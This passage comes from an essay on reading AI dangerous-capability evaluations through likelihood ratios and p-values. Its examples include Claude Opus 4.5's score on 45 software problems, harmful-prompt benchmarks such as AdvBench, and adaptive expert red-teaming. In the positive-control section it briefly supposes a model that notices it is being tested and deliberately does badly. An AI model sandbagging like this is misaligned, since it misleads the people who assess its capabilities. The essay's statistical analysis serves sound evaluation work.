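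Successes and failures cancel less neatly for 50% and 70% than for 40% and 60%. Each success is 1.4 times as probable under 70%, so the 21 successes together are about 1,170 times as probable. Each failure is 1.67 times as probable under 50%, so the 24 failures together are about 211,000 times as probable. Dividing 211,000 by 1,170 gives a likelihood ratio of about 180 in favor of 50%.

The score is therefore very strong evidence against a 70% success rate when the alternative is 50%, but the evidence against 60% does not reach even the lower benchmark. The score is practically no evidence that the model is below the threshold rather than exactly at it. If a 60% success rate were already dangerous, it would be very misleading for a developer to report only the ratio of 180.

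One safeguard is to publish the likelihood function, or at least an interval taken from it. Blume and Choi define a support interval as the set of values that the data support best at a chosen level. For a result of 21 out of 45, the rates whose likelihood is at least one-eighth of the maximum, which corresponds to the lower benchmark, run from 32% to 62%. The 50% threshold is well inside that interval. At one thirty-second of the maximum, the interval widens to 28% to 66%.

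Evans finds the numbers 8 and 32 arbitrary. He also objects that they depend on a universal scale of evidence that nobody has shown to exist. Hacking abandoned the law partly because of a similar doubt. Rohde compares the ratio to a unit of heat, which means the same for every air conditioner, because a ratio of 8 always multiplies the odds by 8. That is a good defence of the ratio but not of the labels, because calling 8 the end of weak evidence is as much a convention as calling a p-value of 0.05 significant, although readers can at least use the urns to judge the convention for 8 themselves.

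### How often strong evidence misleads

A large likelihood ratio can favour a false hypothesis, because a capable model can score poorly by chance. Royall called this misleading evidence. If one hypothesis is true, the probability of a result that favours a stated rival by a factor of *k* or more is at most 1/*k*.

To see why, suppose that the model's true success rate is 60% and the rival hypothesis is that it is 40%. Every score that favours 40% by at least 8 to 1 is at least eight times as probable under 40% as under 60%, so the combined probability of these scores under 60% is at most an eighth of their combined probability under 40%. Their combined probability under 40% can't exceed 1, so the 60% model has at most a 1/8 chance, or 12.5%, of getting one of them. For a ratio of 32, the limit is about 3.1%. The argument doesn't depend on the particular success rates or on the binomial model,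 so the limit holds for any two hypotheses named in advance and any fixed number of tasks.

The true chance of misleading evidence is usually far lower than the law's upper limit. On a test of 45 problems, a score of 20 favours a 40% success rate over a 60% one by 7.6 to 1, and a score of 19 does so by 17 to 1, so a ratio of at least 8 requires a score of 19 or lower. A model with a true success rate of 60% would score that low only 1.2% of the time. A ratio of at least 32 requires a score of 18 or lower, which the same model would get 0.5% of the time.

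Royall found a sharper limit for large samples in 2000. If the two hypotheses are *c* standard errors apart, the probability of misleading evidence of strength *k* is approximately

Φ(−*c*/2 − ln(*k*)/*c*)

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. Plotted against *c*, this makes a bump. Two hypotheses that are very close together give almost the same predictions, so hardly any result can favour one of them strongly. Two that are far apart are hard to confuse. The peak lies between these extremes, at *c* = √(2 ln *k*), and its height is Φ(−√(2 ln *k*)). This works out at about 0.021 for a ratio of 8 and 0.004 for a ratio of 32. For a test with 45 problems, the riskiest rival at the level of 8 is about 15 percentage points from the truth. (The 0.5% for the software problems is slightly above Royall's 0.004 because his formula is only an approximation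 for a sample of this size.)

Blume and Choi use the same result to answer the objection that a researcher can choose the rival hypothesis after seeing the data. They calculate the probability that at least one false value on a given side of the true one will have a likelihood at least *k* times as high. With a fixed sample, this probability is again about Φ(−√(2 ln *k*)), so choosing the best-fitting rival afterwards does surprisingly little harm. Searching on both sides doubles this probability. In the running example, some lower rate is favored over 50% by at least 8 to 1 only if the model solves 15 problems or fewer, which a model with a true rate of 50% would do 1.8% of the time.

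This calculation partly answers Mayo. It shows that if the true success rate is 50%, it is hard to produce strong evidence against it by trying out other success rates. But the calculation does not cover her made-to-measure hypothesis, that the model was bound to solve exactly the problems it solved, because that hypothesis is not a success rate.

Followers of Royall use these probabilities differently from Mayo. *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (2014) explains that they use the probability of misleading evidence to plan an experiment but think it should not appear in the report of the result. They hold that once the data are in, the likelihood ratio contains all the evidence. Blume and Choi distinguish the chance that a study will produce misleading evidence from the chance that evidence already observed is misleading. The second depends on prior odds. For the reader who began with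 even odds between 40% and 60%, the chance that the score of 21 is misleading is 23%.

### Weak evidence

A test often produces no strong evidence for either hypothesis. Neyman and Pearson's rule assigns every score to one of two actions, but likelihood ratios allow a third verdict, that the evidence is weak. *Evidential Analysis* (2024) takes a similar approach to comparing statistical models, sorting results into strong evidence for one model, strong evidence for the other, and weak or inconclusive evidence.

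With 45 problems and a benchmark likelihood ratio of 8, scores from 20 to 25, including Claude Opus 4.5's 21, are only weak evidence for whether a model's true success rate is 40% or 60%. A model with a true rate of 60% would score in this range 31% of the time. In 1.2% of cases its score would be misleading, favoring 40% by at least 8 to 1, and in the remaining cases it would favor 60% by at least 8 to 1. The same model would fall on the wrong side of Anthropic's threshold 9% of the time.

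The fall from 9% to 1.2% comes from calling the evidence weak for nearly a third of such models. The developer must still decide whether to release them. If it treats weak evidence as reassurance, it will clear dangerous models more often than it would under the old threshold, so the third verdict helps only if it leads to more testing or more caution.

*Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification* explains that a handful of observations can hardly ever produce a large likelihood ratio in either direction. As the sample grows, misleading evidence first becomes more common, replacing some of the weak evidence, and later dies away. The following figures are for a model with a true success rate of 60%, a rival hypothesis of 40% and a benchmark of 8.

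| Number of problems | Chance of misleading evidence | Chance of weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 100% |
| 26 | 2.2% | 46% |
| 45 | 1.2% | 31% |
| 200 | under 0.1% | under 1% |

With five problems, even a score of zero favours 40% by only 7.6 to 1, so the test can never produce evidence at this level, whether misleading or correct. A developer that reported only its rate of misleading evidence could therefore achieve a low rate by testing almost nothing. The sum of the two probabilities is a better measure of a test. It falls as the sample grows, apart from small jumps that occur because scores are whole numbers.

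Adding problems helps less if a model tends to solve or fail similar ones together. Baskurt and Strug face the same difficulty in genetics, because relatives share many traits. They calculate the likelihood as if relatives were independent, then apply an adjustment that Royall and Tsou worked out in 2003. The adjustment raises the likelihood ratio to a power, which is below 1 when the observations are positively correlated. If correlations between the software problems doubled the variance of the total score, the power would be one-half, and the ratio of 3.4 would shrink to about 1.8. Without the adjustment, misleading evidence could be more common than Royall's formula predicts.

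A related problem, Evans argues, is that most models contain unknown quantities besides the one of interest, such as the difficulty of each software problem. Comparing two success rates then also means dealing with 45 unknown difficulties, and Evans sees no general way to do that using only the likelihood. One common method fills in whatever values fit the data best. Baskurt and Strug note that Royall's large-sample limit still holds for this method, but Evans replies that its output is not really a likelihood, since it need not be proportional to the probability of any observed data. The calculation for 21 of 45 is simple only because the binomial model leaves out the difficulties.

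### When the model solves nothing

A rule-out evaluation is most reassuring when the model solves no tasks. If the model's success rate is *p*, the probability that it fails all *n* independent tasks is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For ten tasks, this probability is 0.904 at a success rate of 1%, 0.599 at 5% and 0.107 at 20%.

Zero successes in ten tasks therefore favours a success rate of 1% over 20% by about 8.4 to 1, just above Royall's lower benchmark, but favours 1% over 5% by only 1.5 to 1. Even a success rate of zero, which makes ten failures certain, is favoured over 5% by only 1.7 to 1, so ten failures can't be good evidence against 5%, whatever rate it is compared with. To favour 1% over 5% by 8 to 1, the model would have to fail 51 tasks in a row, and for 32 to 1 it would have to fail 85.

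Whether a 5% success rate matters depends on the task. If a malicious user can try as often as they like and can recognise a correct answer, a model that succeeds one time in 20 may be nearly as useful as one that always succeeds.

The p-value against a 20% success rate is also 0.107, because no score is lower than zero and so there are no more extreme results to include. A significance tester reports this number alone, while a follower of Royall divides the probability of a zero score under a rival hypothesis by 0.107.

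A single success can reverse which success rate the likelihood ratio favours. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded for one pathogen out of ten on a DNA-design test. If the pathogens count as independent trials, the likelihood ratio is 2.9 to 1 in favour of a 20% success rate over 1%. If the model had failed on that pathogen too, the ratio would have been 8.4 to 1 in favour of the 1% rate.

### The evidential ceiling

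How much reassurance a perfect result can give therefore depends on the size of the test, and a developer can calculate it beforehand. Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, part of a company that sells security testing, calls this limit an evidential ceiling. It is the largest factor by which one result can change the odds between acceptable and elevated risk, given a fixed amount of testing. Every test has one ceiling for reassuring results and another for worrying ones. With a fixed list of harmful prompts, the most reassuring result is no harmful answers, so the length of the list sets the ceiling for reassurance. Scoring or presenting the answers differently cannot raise it.

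Kaur's main example is the 520 prompts of AdvBench. Suppose the elevated risk is one harmful answer per 1,000 prompts and the acceptable risk is half that, because safety reports most commonly claim a 50% reduction. Over the whole test, the riskier model would give about half a harmful answer on average, and the safer one about a quarter. The riskier model has a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers and the safer one has a 77% chance, so a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, or about 1.3 to 1 in favour of the safer model, which is less evidence than one white ball. It would take about 4,200 clean prompts to reach a ratio of 8.

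This figure is low partly because the two rates being compared are so close together. The same 520 clean answers favour a rate of one in 1,000 over one in 100 by about 110 to 1. They are strong evidence that harmful answers are rare, but they hardly help to show whether a developer has halved an already low rate.

Kaur uses such comparisons to argue against the view that safety benchmarks are worthless. If the elevated rate is 1% and the acceptable rate 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts favours the safer model by about 14 to 1, which Kaur says is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer would be. But at these rates, one harmful answer in 520 also favours the safer model, by about 7 to 1, because the riskier model should have given about five. By Kaur's formulas, one harmful answer favours the riskier model, but less strongly than a clean result favours the safer one, only when the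 elevated rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. Below that range, one harmful answer is the stronger evidence. At the original rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it favours the riskier model by 1.54 to 1.

Even an enormous list of prompts is not enough to test for very rare harms. If a developer can run at most 100,000 independent prompts and the elevated rate is below about one in 70,000, a perfect result cannot halve the odds that the model is the riskier one. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is this rare, since nobody has good estimates. But where a danger might be this rare, Kaur recommends that developers look for another kind of evidence instead of enlarging the benchmark.

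### Why a failed attempt needs a positive control

A fixed list of prompts can provide only limited evidence because dangerous and acceptable models both nearly always give harmless answers. An alternative is to have an expert adapt each question to the previous answer, which may often draw out harmful help from a dangerous model but seldom from an acceptable one. In Kaur's invented example, such a testing campaign would succeed 90% of the time with a dangerous model and 10% of the time with an acceptable one. If the campaign fails, the result is 9 to 1 evidence that the model is acceptable, as much as about 4,400 harmless answers would give at the rates in the AdvBench example.

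If the same campaign would also succeed 85% of the time with an acceptable model, its failure favors "acceptable" over "dangerous" by only 1.5 to 1. The developer could advertise a 90% success rate against dangerous models in both cases, so that figure alone does not show how strong the evidence from a failure is. The number of trials is also easy to exaggerate. An expert who asks 100 questions, each based on the last answer, has run one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different person or a fresh random seed, and with no shared information. Kaur's employer might benefit if developers bought more skilled testing, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

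To calculate this ratio, the developer must know how often the test detects the capability in a model that has it. Kaur therefore asks for a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. Biologists similarly check a virus test on a sample known to contain the virus. If the test finds nothing there, a negative result from a patient is not evidence that the patient is uninfected. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how the tests perform on them. Kaur's proposed reporting template includes that figure.

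For the 45 software problems, a positive control would be a model known to have reached the checkpoint that Anthropic used the test to track. If such a model had a 70% success rate, Claude Opus 4.5's score of 21 would be strong evidence that Opus 4.5 was less capable than that model. If the rate were 50%, the same score would hardly distinguish the two models, and we can't infer the rate from the threshold alone.

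A positive control also has weaknesses. If the tested model recognises that it is being evaluated and deliberately does badly, but the reference model doesn't, the reference model's results will make the test look more sensitive than it is. The developer also needs to know how often the test would raise an alarm about an acceptable model. Kaur considers this even harder to measure, although an upper limit is enough for a cautious estimate. For a capability that no model has yet shown, such as designing a new kind of biological weapon, there may be no reference model to test. Human experts are a possible substitute, as in Anthropic's virology questions, but a model can beat experts at answering questions and still lack skills that the experts take for granted.

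## Keeping the p-value and reading it through its likelihood function

Royall wanted researchers to stop treating p-values as measures of evidence. Lew, the pharmacologist who replied to Mayo, agrees with Royall that the evidence lies in the likelihood function, but thinks p-values are worth keeping. *To P or not to P* (Lew, 2013) argues that a p-value identifies a likelihood function, much as a catalogue number tells you little about a book but lets you find it.

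If this works for threshold tests, developers could publish p-values for readers who care about error rates, and followers of Royall could convert them into likelihood ratios.

### A cloud of p-values

Lew makes his case with simulations of Student's t-test, which compares the averages of two groups. He simulated a million experiments with ten measurements in each group. For each experiment, he drew the true difference between the groups at random between −4 and 4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual measurements scatter). He then plotted the p-values against the true differences. At both edges of the graph, the points lie near the bottom because large differences nearly always give small p-values. In the middle, where there is no difference, the points spread over the full height.

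A vertical slice through the cloud shows which p-values to expect from one true difference, which helps a researcher plan an experiment. After the experiment, the researcher knows the p-value and wants to learn about the difference. A horizontal slice at the observed p-value shows how often each true difference produced it. Because Lew drew all the differences equally often, the slice is thicker where a difference makes that p-value more probable, so it has the shape of the likelihood function. When he kept only the experiments with p-values between 0.0095 and 0.0105, the distribution of their true differences matched the likelihood function he had calculated for a p-value of 0.01.

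In Lew's example, a p-value of 0.01 supports a difference of 1.5 standard deviations about 17 times as strongly as no difference, and a difference of two standard deviations about six times as strongly. (An exact calculation gives about 15 rather than 17.) These p-values are two-tailed. They count extreme results in both directions, so the likelihood function has two identical humps, one for positive differences and one for negative ones. Lew therefore prefers one-tailed p-values. The same data give a one-tailed p-value of 0.005 and a function with a single hump. The ratio for 1.5 standard deviations doubles from about 15 to about 30, because if there were no real difference, only half of the results this extreme would be in the observed direction.

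Lew used to teach students to just use two-tailed tests, but has since changed the slide. He argues that, contrary to the usual worry, a one-tailed test doesn't force researchers to ignore a surprising result in the other direction, because a one-tailed p-value of 0.995 is just as extreme as one of 0.005. This also applies to threshold tests. If a developer tests for low scores and the model solves 29 of 45 problems, the p-value against a 50% success rate is 0.98. Someone looking only for small p-values would overlook this result, but the score favours a success rate of 60% over 40% by almost 200 to 1.

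### From power to likelihood

Lew calculates the likelihood function from the test's power. For a true effect θ, the power at significance level α is

f(θ) = P(p-value ≤ α, if the true effect is θ)

Raising α slightly raises the power by the probability that the p-value falls between the old α and the new one. Dividing that increase by the change in α gives the probability density of the p-value at α. When α is set to the observed p-value, this density is the likelihood of θ, apart from a constant that cancels in any ratio. The likelihood function is therefore the derivative of the power with respect to α. Lew's code finds it by calculating the power a ten-millionth above and a ten-millionth below the observed p-value, and repeats this for each possible effect.

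For the 45 software problems, we can calculate the likelihood ratio by subtraction instead of calculus, because scores are whole numbers. A model with a 60% success rate has a probability of 0.048 of scoring 21 or lower and 0.025 of scoring 20 or lower, so its probability of scoring exactly 21 is 0.023. For a model with a 50% success rate, the same subtraction is 0.383 minus 0.276, or 0.107. Dividing 0.107 by 0.023 gives the likelihood ratio of 4.6 in favour of 50%. The error rates that Neyman and Pearson's followers use to design a test are therefore enough to calculate every likelihood ratio that Royall's followers want.

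### Decoding the p-value of a threshold test

To work back from a published p-value to the score, a reader needs to know the number of problems, the success rate the developer tested, whether low or high scores counted as extreme, and the calculation method. With 45 problems, a tested rate of 50%, low scores counting as extreme and the exact binomial formula, the p-values for scores of 20, 21 and 22 are 0.276, 0.383 and 0.5. A published value of 0.38, or even 0.4, can therefore only mean a score of 21. From the score, the reader can draw the whole likelihood function. Testing the same score against a rate of 60% gives a p-value of 0.048, but the reader would recover the same score and likelihood function from it.

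This weakens one of Royall's objections. Rohde's two researchers got p-values of 0.06 and 0.04 from the same report, but anyone who knows their methods can trace both numbers back to six successes, so both index the same evidence. Lew also sees nothing odd in a p-value depending on results that nobody observed. His statement that a friend is taller than 99% of Australian men depends on other men's heights in the same way.

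If any of the details is missing, a reader may not be able to recover the score from the p-value. A two-tailed p-value of 0.77 reported without the direction could come from a score of 21, which is below Anthropic's threshold, or 24, which is above it. If the developer approximates the binomial formula with a normal curve without saying so, as many textbooks recommend doing, a score of 21 gives 0.327, almost exactly halfway between the exact values for 20 and 21.

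If a developer reports only "p < 0.05", readers can tell only that the score was somewhere from 0 to 16. Sixteen successes favour a success rate of 30% over 50% by about 5 to 1, but ten favour it by nearly 800 to 1. Fisher often published p-values in this form because he worked from printed tables, which have been unnecessary for decades.

### Equal p-values and unequal evidence

The number of problems is the most important detail. The following three scores have almost the same p-value against a success rate of 50%. The last column gives the success rates whose likelihood is at least one-eighth of the maximum.

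| Score | p-value against 50% | Likelihood ratio, 50% over 60% | Well-supported rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 0.38 | 1.8 | 14% to 71% |
| 21 of 45 | 0.38 | 4.6 | 32% to 62% |
| 221 of 450 | 0.37 | 49,000 | 44% to 54% |

All three scores are compatible with a 50% success rate, and the p-values show this correctly. But a developer worried that the model's success rate is 60% learns almost nothing from the ten-problem test, while the 450-problem test nearly rules that rate out. A model with a 60% success rate should solve about 270 of the 450 problems, and a score of 221 is nearly five standard deviations below that.

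Lew found the same pattern when he simulated t-tests with 3, 5, 10 and 100 measurements per group. For a fixed p-value of 0.025, the likelihood function became narrower and moved closer to zero as the groups grew. Critics of p-values often cite this dependence on sample size as a defect, but Lew thinks their question is too simple, because evidence has specificity as well as strength. A small p-value from a small sample is evidence against the tested value but leaves the true value very uncertain, while the same p-value from a large sample also shows roughly where the true value is. He proposes reporting the sample size with every p-value.

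Even without the sample size, a p-value is not entirely useless. *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses* shows that, for normally distributed measurements, a one-tailed p-value below 0.5 fixes the ratio between the best-fitting value and the tested one, whatever the sample size. If *z* is the number of standard errors that corresponds to the p-value, the ratio is

exp(*z*²/2)

For a p-value of 0.05, the likelihood ratio between the best-fitting rate and the threshold is 3.9, so the data can't favour any rival rate over the threshold more strongly than that. Reaching Royall's benchmark of 8 takes a p-value of about 0.021, and reaching 32 takes about 0.004. In a later guide for fellow pharmacologists, *A reckless guide to P-values*, Lew (2019) therefore calls the evidence in a p-value near 0.05 "trivial". But a developer usually wants to compare two particular rates, such as 50% and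 60%, rather than the threshold and the best-fitting rate, and that comparison requires the sample size.

*Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values* (Aust, Pawel and Wagenmakers, 2026) uses the sample size to convert p-values into Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio in which at least one hypothesis is an average over many possible effects, weighted by how plausible each one seemed beforehand. For two-tailed p-values below 0.10, the Bayes factor in favour of no effect is approximately three times the p-value times the square root of the sample size. A p-value of 0.05 from 100 observations gives 1.5, which very slightly favours no effect, though most researchers would reject that hypothesis. With a more precise version of the formula, a p-value of 0.01 is evidence for an effect by 3.65 to 1 in a sample of 50, but evidence against one by 3.63 to 1 in a sample of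 10,000.

When Aust and colleagues tried their approximation on 704 published t-tests, it was wrong by more than a factor of three only in very small samples. Unlike Lew's method, it compares one exact value with a spread of alternatives, and a developer has little reason to care whether a model's success rate is exactly 50%. It also requires a prior distribution, which Lew's method does not.

Grendár (2011), in *Is the p-value a good measure of evidence?*, makes a formal objection to p-values based on sample size. Grendár argues that as data accumulate, strong evidence against a hypothesis should become more reliable, until it almost never counts against a true one. A p-value below 0.01 doesn't meet this standard, because a true hypothesis produces such a value 1% of the time at any sample size. If the tested hypothesis is true in 90% of cases, about 8% of these "strong" results will be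 misleading even in very large tests. With a fixed threshold for the likelihood ratio, that share falls toward zero as the sample grows.

Grendár's objection is sound against anyone who uses the same cut-off for tests of every size, but it has little force against Lew, who reads the p-value together with the sample size. In a test with 100,000 problems, a p-value of 0.01 for the hypothesis that the rate is 50% corresponds to a likelihood function that is higher at 50% than at any rate more than a percentage point away.

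### When the decoding fails

A reader who knows the sample size may still be unable to recover the likelihood function if the p-value has been adjusted. Researchers who run many tests often adjust their p-values to limit the chance of any false alarm. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and caps the result at 1. If a developer ran 20 evaluations and adjusted the results this way, every score from 17 to 45 on the software problems would have an adjusted p-value of 1, so a reader could not tell from it whether the model had solved 17 problems or all of them. Aust and colleagues exclude adjusted p-values from their method for the same reason.

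Lew thinks adjusting a p-value for multiple tests also changes the question it addresses. He uses a cartoon in which scientists test 20 colours of jelly bean for a link with acne and find a significant result only for green. The unadjusted p-value is about green jelly beans, whereas the adjusted test is of the hypothesis that no colour has any effect. Testing the other colours cannot have altered the data on green, so Lew says the evidence about green is unchanged. But testing so many colours did make a false alarm somewhere more probable, and he knows of no statistical method for weighing the two against each other. He recommends testing green again with new data. He takes a similar view of adjustments for when a researcher decides to stop collecting data.

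Repeated attempts at the same problem cause a different difficulty. Anthropic's threshold for the 45 problems was a success rate averaged over ten trials, or 450 attempts. Suppose a model succeeds in 210 of them, which is again 46.7%, and the developer calculates a p-value of 0.086 as if all the attempts were independent. A reader who converts that p-value to a likelihood ratio on the same assumption will conclude that the result favours 50% over 60% by 4.3 million to 1. But if the ten attempts at each problem always had the same outcome, the test produced only 45 independent results, and the correct ratio is 4.6 to 1.

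Attempts at the same problem are usually partly correlated. If the correlation were 0.5, the 450 attempts would be equivalent to about 82 independent ones, and the ratio would be about 16. Aust and colleagues base their formula on this effective sample size, but readers cannot calculate that size from a p-value and a count of attempts. They need the results for each problem.

A test may also involve more than one unknown quantity. Lew avoids this in his t-tests by expressing the difference between the groups in standard deviations, so his function shows the size of the difference relative to the scatter but not in the original units. In Anthropic's trial of virus protocols, one threshold was a score twice as high with the model as without it. A p-value for the hypothesis of no difference and the number of participants would not be enough to tell whether the true ratio was above two. A reader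 would need the average and the scatter in each group.

### Neath's likelihood-based p-value

The statistician Andrew Neath, in *p-Values and the Likelihood Principle*, works in the opposite direction, starting with a likelihood ratio and turning it into a p-value. He divides the likelihood of the tested rate by that of the best-fitting rate, which gives a number between 0 and 1 that he calls *LR*. He then calculates

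*z* = √(−2 ln *LR*)

and looks up the probability that a normal variable lies at least *z* standard deviations from its mean, on one side or on both.

Neath's example is three successes in 12 trials, tested against a success rate of 50%. The ordinary p-value is 0.073 if the researcher planned 12 trials and 0.033 if the plan was to continue until the third success. The likelihood ratio is 0.208 under both plans, so *z* is 1.77 and Neath's p-value is 0.038 either way. He hopes that the familiar scale will help readers who have no feeling for likelihood ratios. A two-tailed p-value of 0.05, for instance, corresponds to a ratio of 0.15, which means that the best-fitting rate is almost seven times as well supported as the tested one. (Two entries in his conversion table are wrong. A one-tailed p-value of 0.005 corresponds to a ratio of 0.036, not 0.067.)

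For threshold tests, Neath's method has the same weakness as an ordinary p-value reported without a sample size, because it keeps only the comparison with the best-fitting rate. A score of 21 out of 45 gives a likelihood ratio of 0.90 and a p-value of 0.33, while 221 out of 450 gives 0.93 and 0.35. A reader who saw only these ratios and p-values could not tell that the second score is overwhelming evidence for 50% over 60% and the first is weak evidence.

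The method also gives up control of error rates, which supporters of significance tests value most. Neath's 0.038 would count as significant at the 5% level, but a true success rate of 50% produces three or fewer successes in 12 trials 7.3% of the time. Neath accepts this because, on Fisher's view, error rates over hypothetical repetitions are irrelevant to the evidence in hand. But most readers are likely to interpret a number labelled as a p-value in the usual way, and a developer that used it to clear models would make more mistakes than those readers expected.

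### What the p-value adds

Lew would keep the p-value mainly because it is compact. Printing a likelihood function beside every result would clutter a paper, and the p-value specifies the same function once readers know the sample size and the type of test. *Give p a chance*, which makes the argument for general readers in The Conversation, compares the p-value to a paper's abstract, which represents the whole paper without all its detail. Lew concedes that the full function gives "a more complete picture" of the evidence. He wants researchers to look at it while they interpret their data, and thinks statistical software should draw it by default.

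Saving space is a sensible reason to report a p-value in pharmacology, where an experiment may produce dozens of measurements that the paper doesn't print. It is a poor reason for most threshold tests, because their results are already short. "21 of 45" takes less space than "p = 0.38, one-tailed exact binomial test against a rate of 50%, 45 problems", and readers can calculate both the p-value and the likelihood function from it, so publishing the p-value as well adds nothing to the likelihood function. If a developer publishes the p-value without the number of problems, readers can't calculate the likelihood function. Lew's method is most useful between these two cases, for example when an older study reports a t-test and the size of each group but not the data.

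Withholding the exact score can make the evidence look stronger than it is. If Anthropic had said only that Claude Opus 4.5 was below the threshold, readers could have used only the probability of scoring 22 or lower. That probability is 91% for a model with a 40% success rate and 8.6% for one with a 60% rate, a likelihood ratio of almost 11 in favour of 40%. The actual score of 21 gives a ratio of only 3.4, because it is close to the highest score that counts as below the threshold.

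Reporting only that a result was "significant" can mislead in the same way. By the reasoning in *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses*, significance at the 5% level can favour the alternative by as much as 20 to 1, because some possible success rates would make a significant result almost certain. If the reader then learned that the one-tailed p-value was exactly 0.05, this maximum would fall to 3.9 to 1.

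## When the threshold covers a range of abilities

Anthropic's threshold for the 45 software problems was any success rate above 50%. The law of likelihood doesn't apply directly to a range like this, because the range doesn't give the observed score a single probability. Statisticians call a hypothesis composite if it covers several rates and simple if it specifies only one.

The score of 21 can favour either side of the threshold, depending on which rates represent the two sides. If models below the threshold typically had a rate of 30% and models above it 50%, the score would favour "above" by 14 to 1. With typical rates of 45% and 70%, it would favour "below" by about 190 to 1.

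Royall knew about this problem. In one of his examples, a standard treatment works for about 20% of patients, and a new one works for nine of the 17 patients who try it. The doctors want to know whether the new treatment's success rate is above 20%. Nine successes favour a rate of 50% over 20% by 89 to 1, but they favour 20% over 90% by 22 to 1, even though 50% and 90% are both above 20%. According to *From Likelihood to Plausibility* (2013), Royall held that the law of likelihood generally doesn't apply to composite hypotheses, such as a rate above 20%. He advised the doctors to compare selected pairs of rates instead.

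Significance tests routinely handle such questions. In *How likelihoodists exaggerate evidence from statistical tests*, Mayo accuses Royall of turning a weakness of his approach into a rule, because he concludes that any genuine test needs a specific alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* explains why his followers accept this restriction. They see "more than 20%" as a set of simple hypotheses. The probability of the result under that set depends on how much weight each hypothesis gets, and they think such weights are too subjective to be part of a measure of evidence.

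### The best-fitting rate on each side

In *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses*, Zhiwei Zhang, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, avoids the weights by using the best-fitting rate to represent each range. For "below 50%", that is 46.7%, the share of problems that Claude Opus 4.5 solved. For "50% or more", it is 50%, because higher rates fit steadily worse. The likelihoods at these two rates are 0.1185 and 0.1073, which gives a ratio of 1.1 to 1 in favour of "below 50%".

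Bickel independently arrived at the same rule in *The Strength of Statistical Evidence for Composite Hypotheses* (2008). *A Likelihood Perspective on Dose-Finding Study Designs in Oncology* (2023) applies it to trials that look for the right dose of a cancer drug.

Zhang derives the direction of the evidence from two assumptions. First, if every rate in one range fits the data better than every rate in another, the data support the first range over the second. Second, if the data support a narrow hypothesis over a rival, they also support anything the narrow hypothesis implies over that rival. In the running example, 46.7% fits better than any rate from 50% upwards, so the data support it over "50% or more". Since 46.7% is below 50%, the data also support "below 50%" over "50% or more". The assumptions do not determine how strong the support is. Zhang measures strength by the ratio of the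 two best fits because it seems natural and agrees with Royall's law when both hypotheses are simple.

This rule directly answers the developer's question without requiring anyone to choose representative rates. For Royall's 17 patients, it favours "more than 20%" by 91 to 1. If one hypothesis implies another, the rule can't favour the first over the second, which Bickel counts as an advantage over p-values and Bayes factors.

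But a score near the threshold can never be strong evidence under this rule, because the threshold belongs to one of the ranges and fits such a score almost as well as any other rate. The result would favour "below 50%" by at least 8 to 1 only if the model solved 15 problems or fewer, and by at least 32 to 1 only if it solved 13 or fewer. A larger test narrows the band of scores that give only weak evidence, but slowly. If the share of solved problems stayed at 46.7%, the developer would need about 940 problems to reach 8 to 1 and about 1,560 to reach 32 to 1.

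No number of problems is enough for a model exactly at the threshold. Zhang shows that the likelihood ratio for such a model keeps fluctuating as the test grows. About 2% of large tests would favour "below 50%" by at least 8 to 1, which is the wrong range for a rate of exactly 50%. Another 2% or so would favour the correct range by at least 8 to 1, and the rest would give weak evidence.

It is hard to blame the rule for this, because no realistic test could distinguish a rate of 49.9% from one of 50%, even though they are on different sides of the line. The remedy is to add a margin to the question, as medical researchers do when they test for non-inferiority. Zhang applies the rule to a trial in which 164 children with a kidney cancer received either chemotherapy or radiation. The response rates were 94.3% for chemotherapy and 90.8% for radiation. The data favour "chemotherapy is at most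 ten percentage points worse" over its opposite by 138 to 1, but favour "chemotherapy is better" by only 1.4 to 1. Similarly, the score of 21 favours a success rate below 60% over one of 60% or more by 5.1 to 1.

A more serious problem is that multiplying the ratios from separate tests doesn't give the ratio for the pooled results, as *Uncertainty analysis and composite hypothesis under the likelihood paradigm* (2015) points out. Suppose a model solves 15 of 45 problems in one test and 21 of 45 in another. The separate ratios in favour of "below 50%" are 12.8 and 1.1, which multiply to about 14. But if we pool the tests, with 36 of 90 problems solved, the ratio is only 6.1. The separate calculations use a different success rate for each test, 33% and 47%, whereas the pooled calculation has to use one rate, 40%, for both. For two simple hypotheses, such as 40% and 60%, multiplying the ratios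 gives the same result as pooling the tests.

The rule also favours wide ranges. It scores "either 10% or 46.7%" as highly as 46.7% alone, although a rate of 10% could hardly have produced a score of 21. Royall worried that someone who considers 10% much more probable than 46.7% should become less confident in this hypothesis after seeing the score, even though the ratio favours it. Zhang replies that this reflects the person's prior beliefs and does not prevent an objective reading of the evidence. But a developer has to decide what to believe about the model, so it can't ignore that the ratio may favour a hypothesis in which it should reasonably become less confident.

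### Two rates named in advance

School examiners have the same problem when they use a computerised mastery test to decide whether a student's ability reaches a cut-off. The test can stop once the answer is clear. Bartroff, Finkelman and Lai (2011), in *Modern Sequential Analysis and its Applications to Computerized Adaptive Testing*, explain that such tests usually have an "indifference region" around the cut-off, where students are so close to it that neither passing nor failing them would be a serious mistake. The test compares the likelihoods of the abilities at the region's two edges.

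For the 45 software problems, the region might run from 40% to 60%. The score of 21 favours 40% over 60% by 3.4 to 1. Zhang's rule gives the same ratio if the ranges are "40% or less" and "60% or more", because the best-fitting rates in those ranges are 40% and 60%, the ones nearest to the score.

The two rates are difficult to justify. Mayo asks in *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* whether the alternative should be a specific value, a vague catch-all, the best-fitting value or one that the test has high power to detect. Even in mastery testing, which has a long tradition of such choices, Bartroff and colleagues say that examiners often choose the lower edge arbitrarily. Choices can also become conventions. In simulations with 268 test items, *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) uses a region that extends 0.25 units of ability to either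 side of the cut-off, and cites Bartroff and colleagues as the source of that region.

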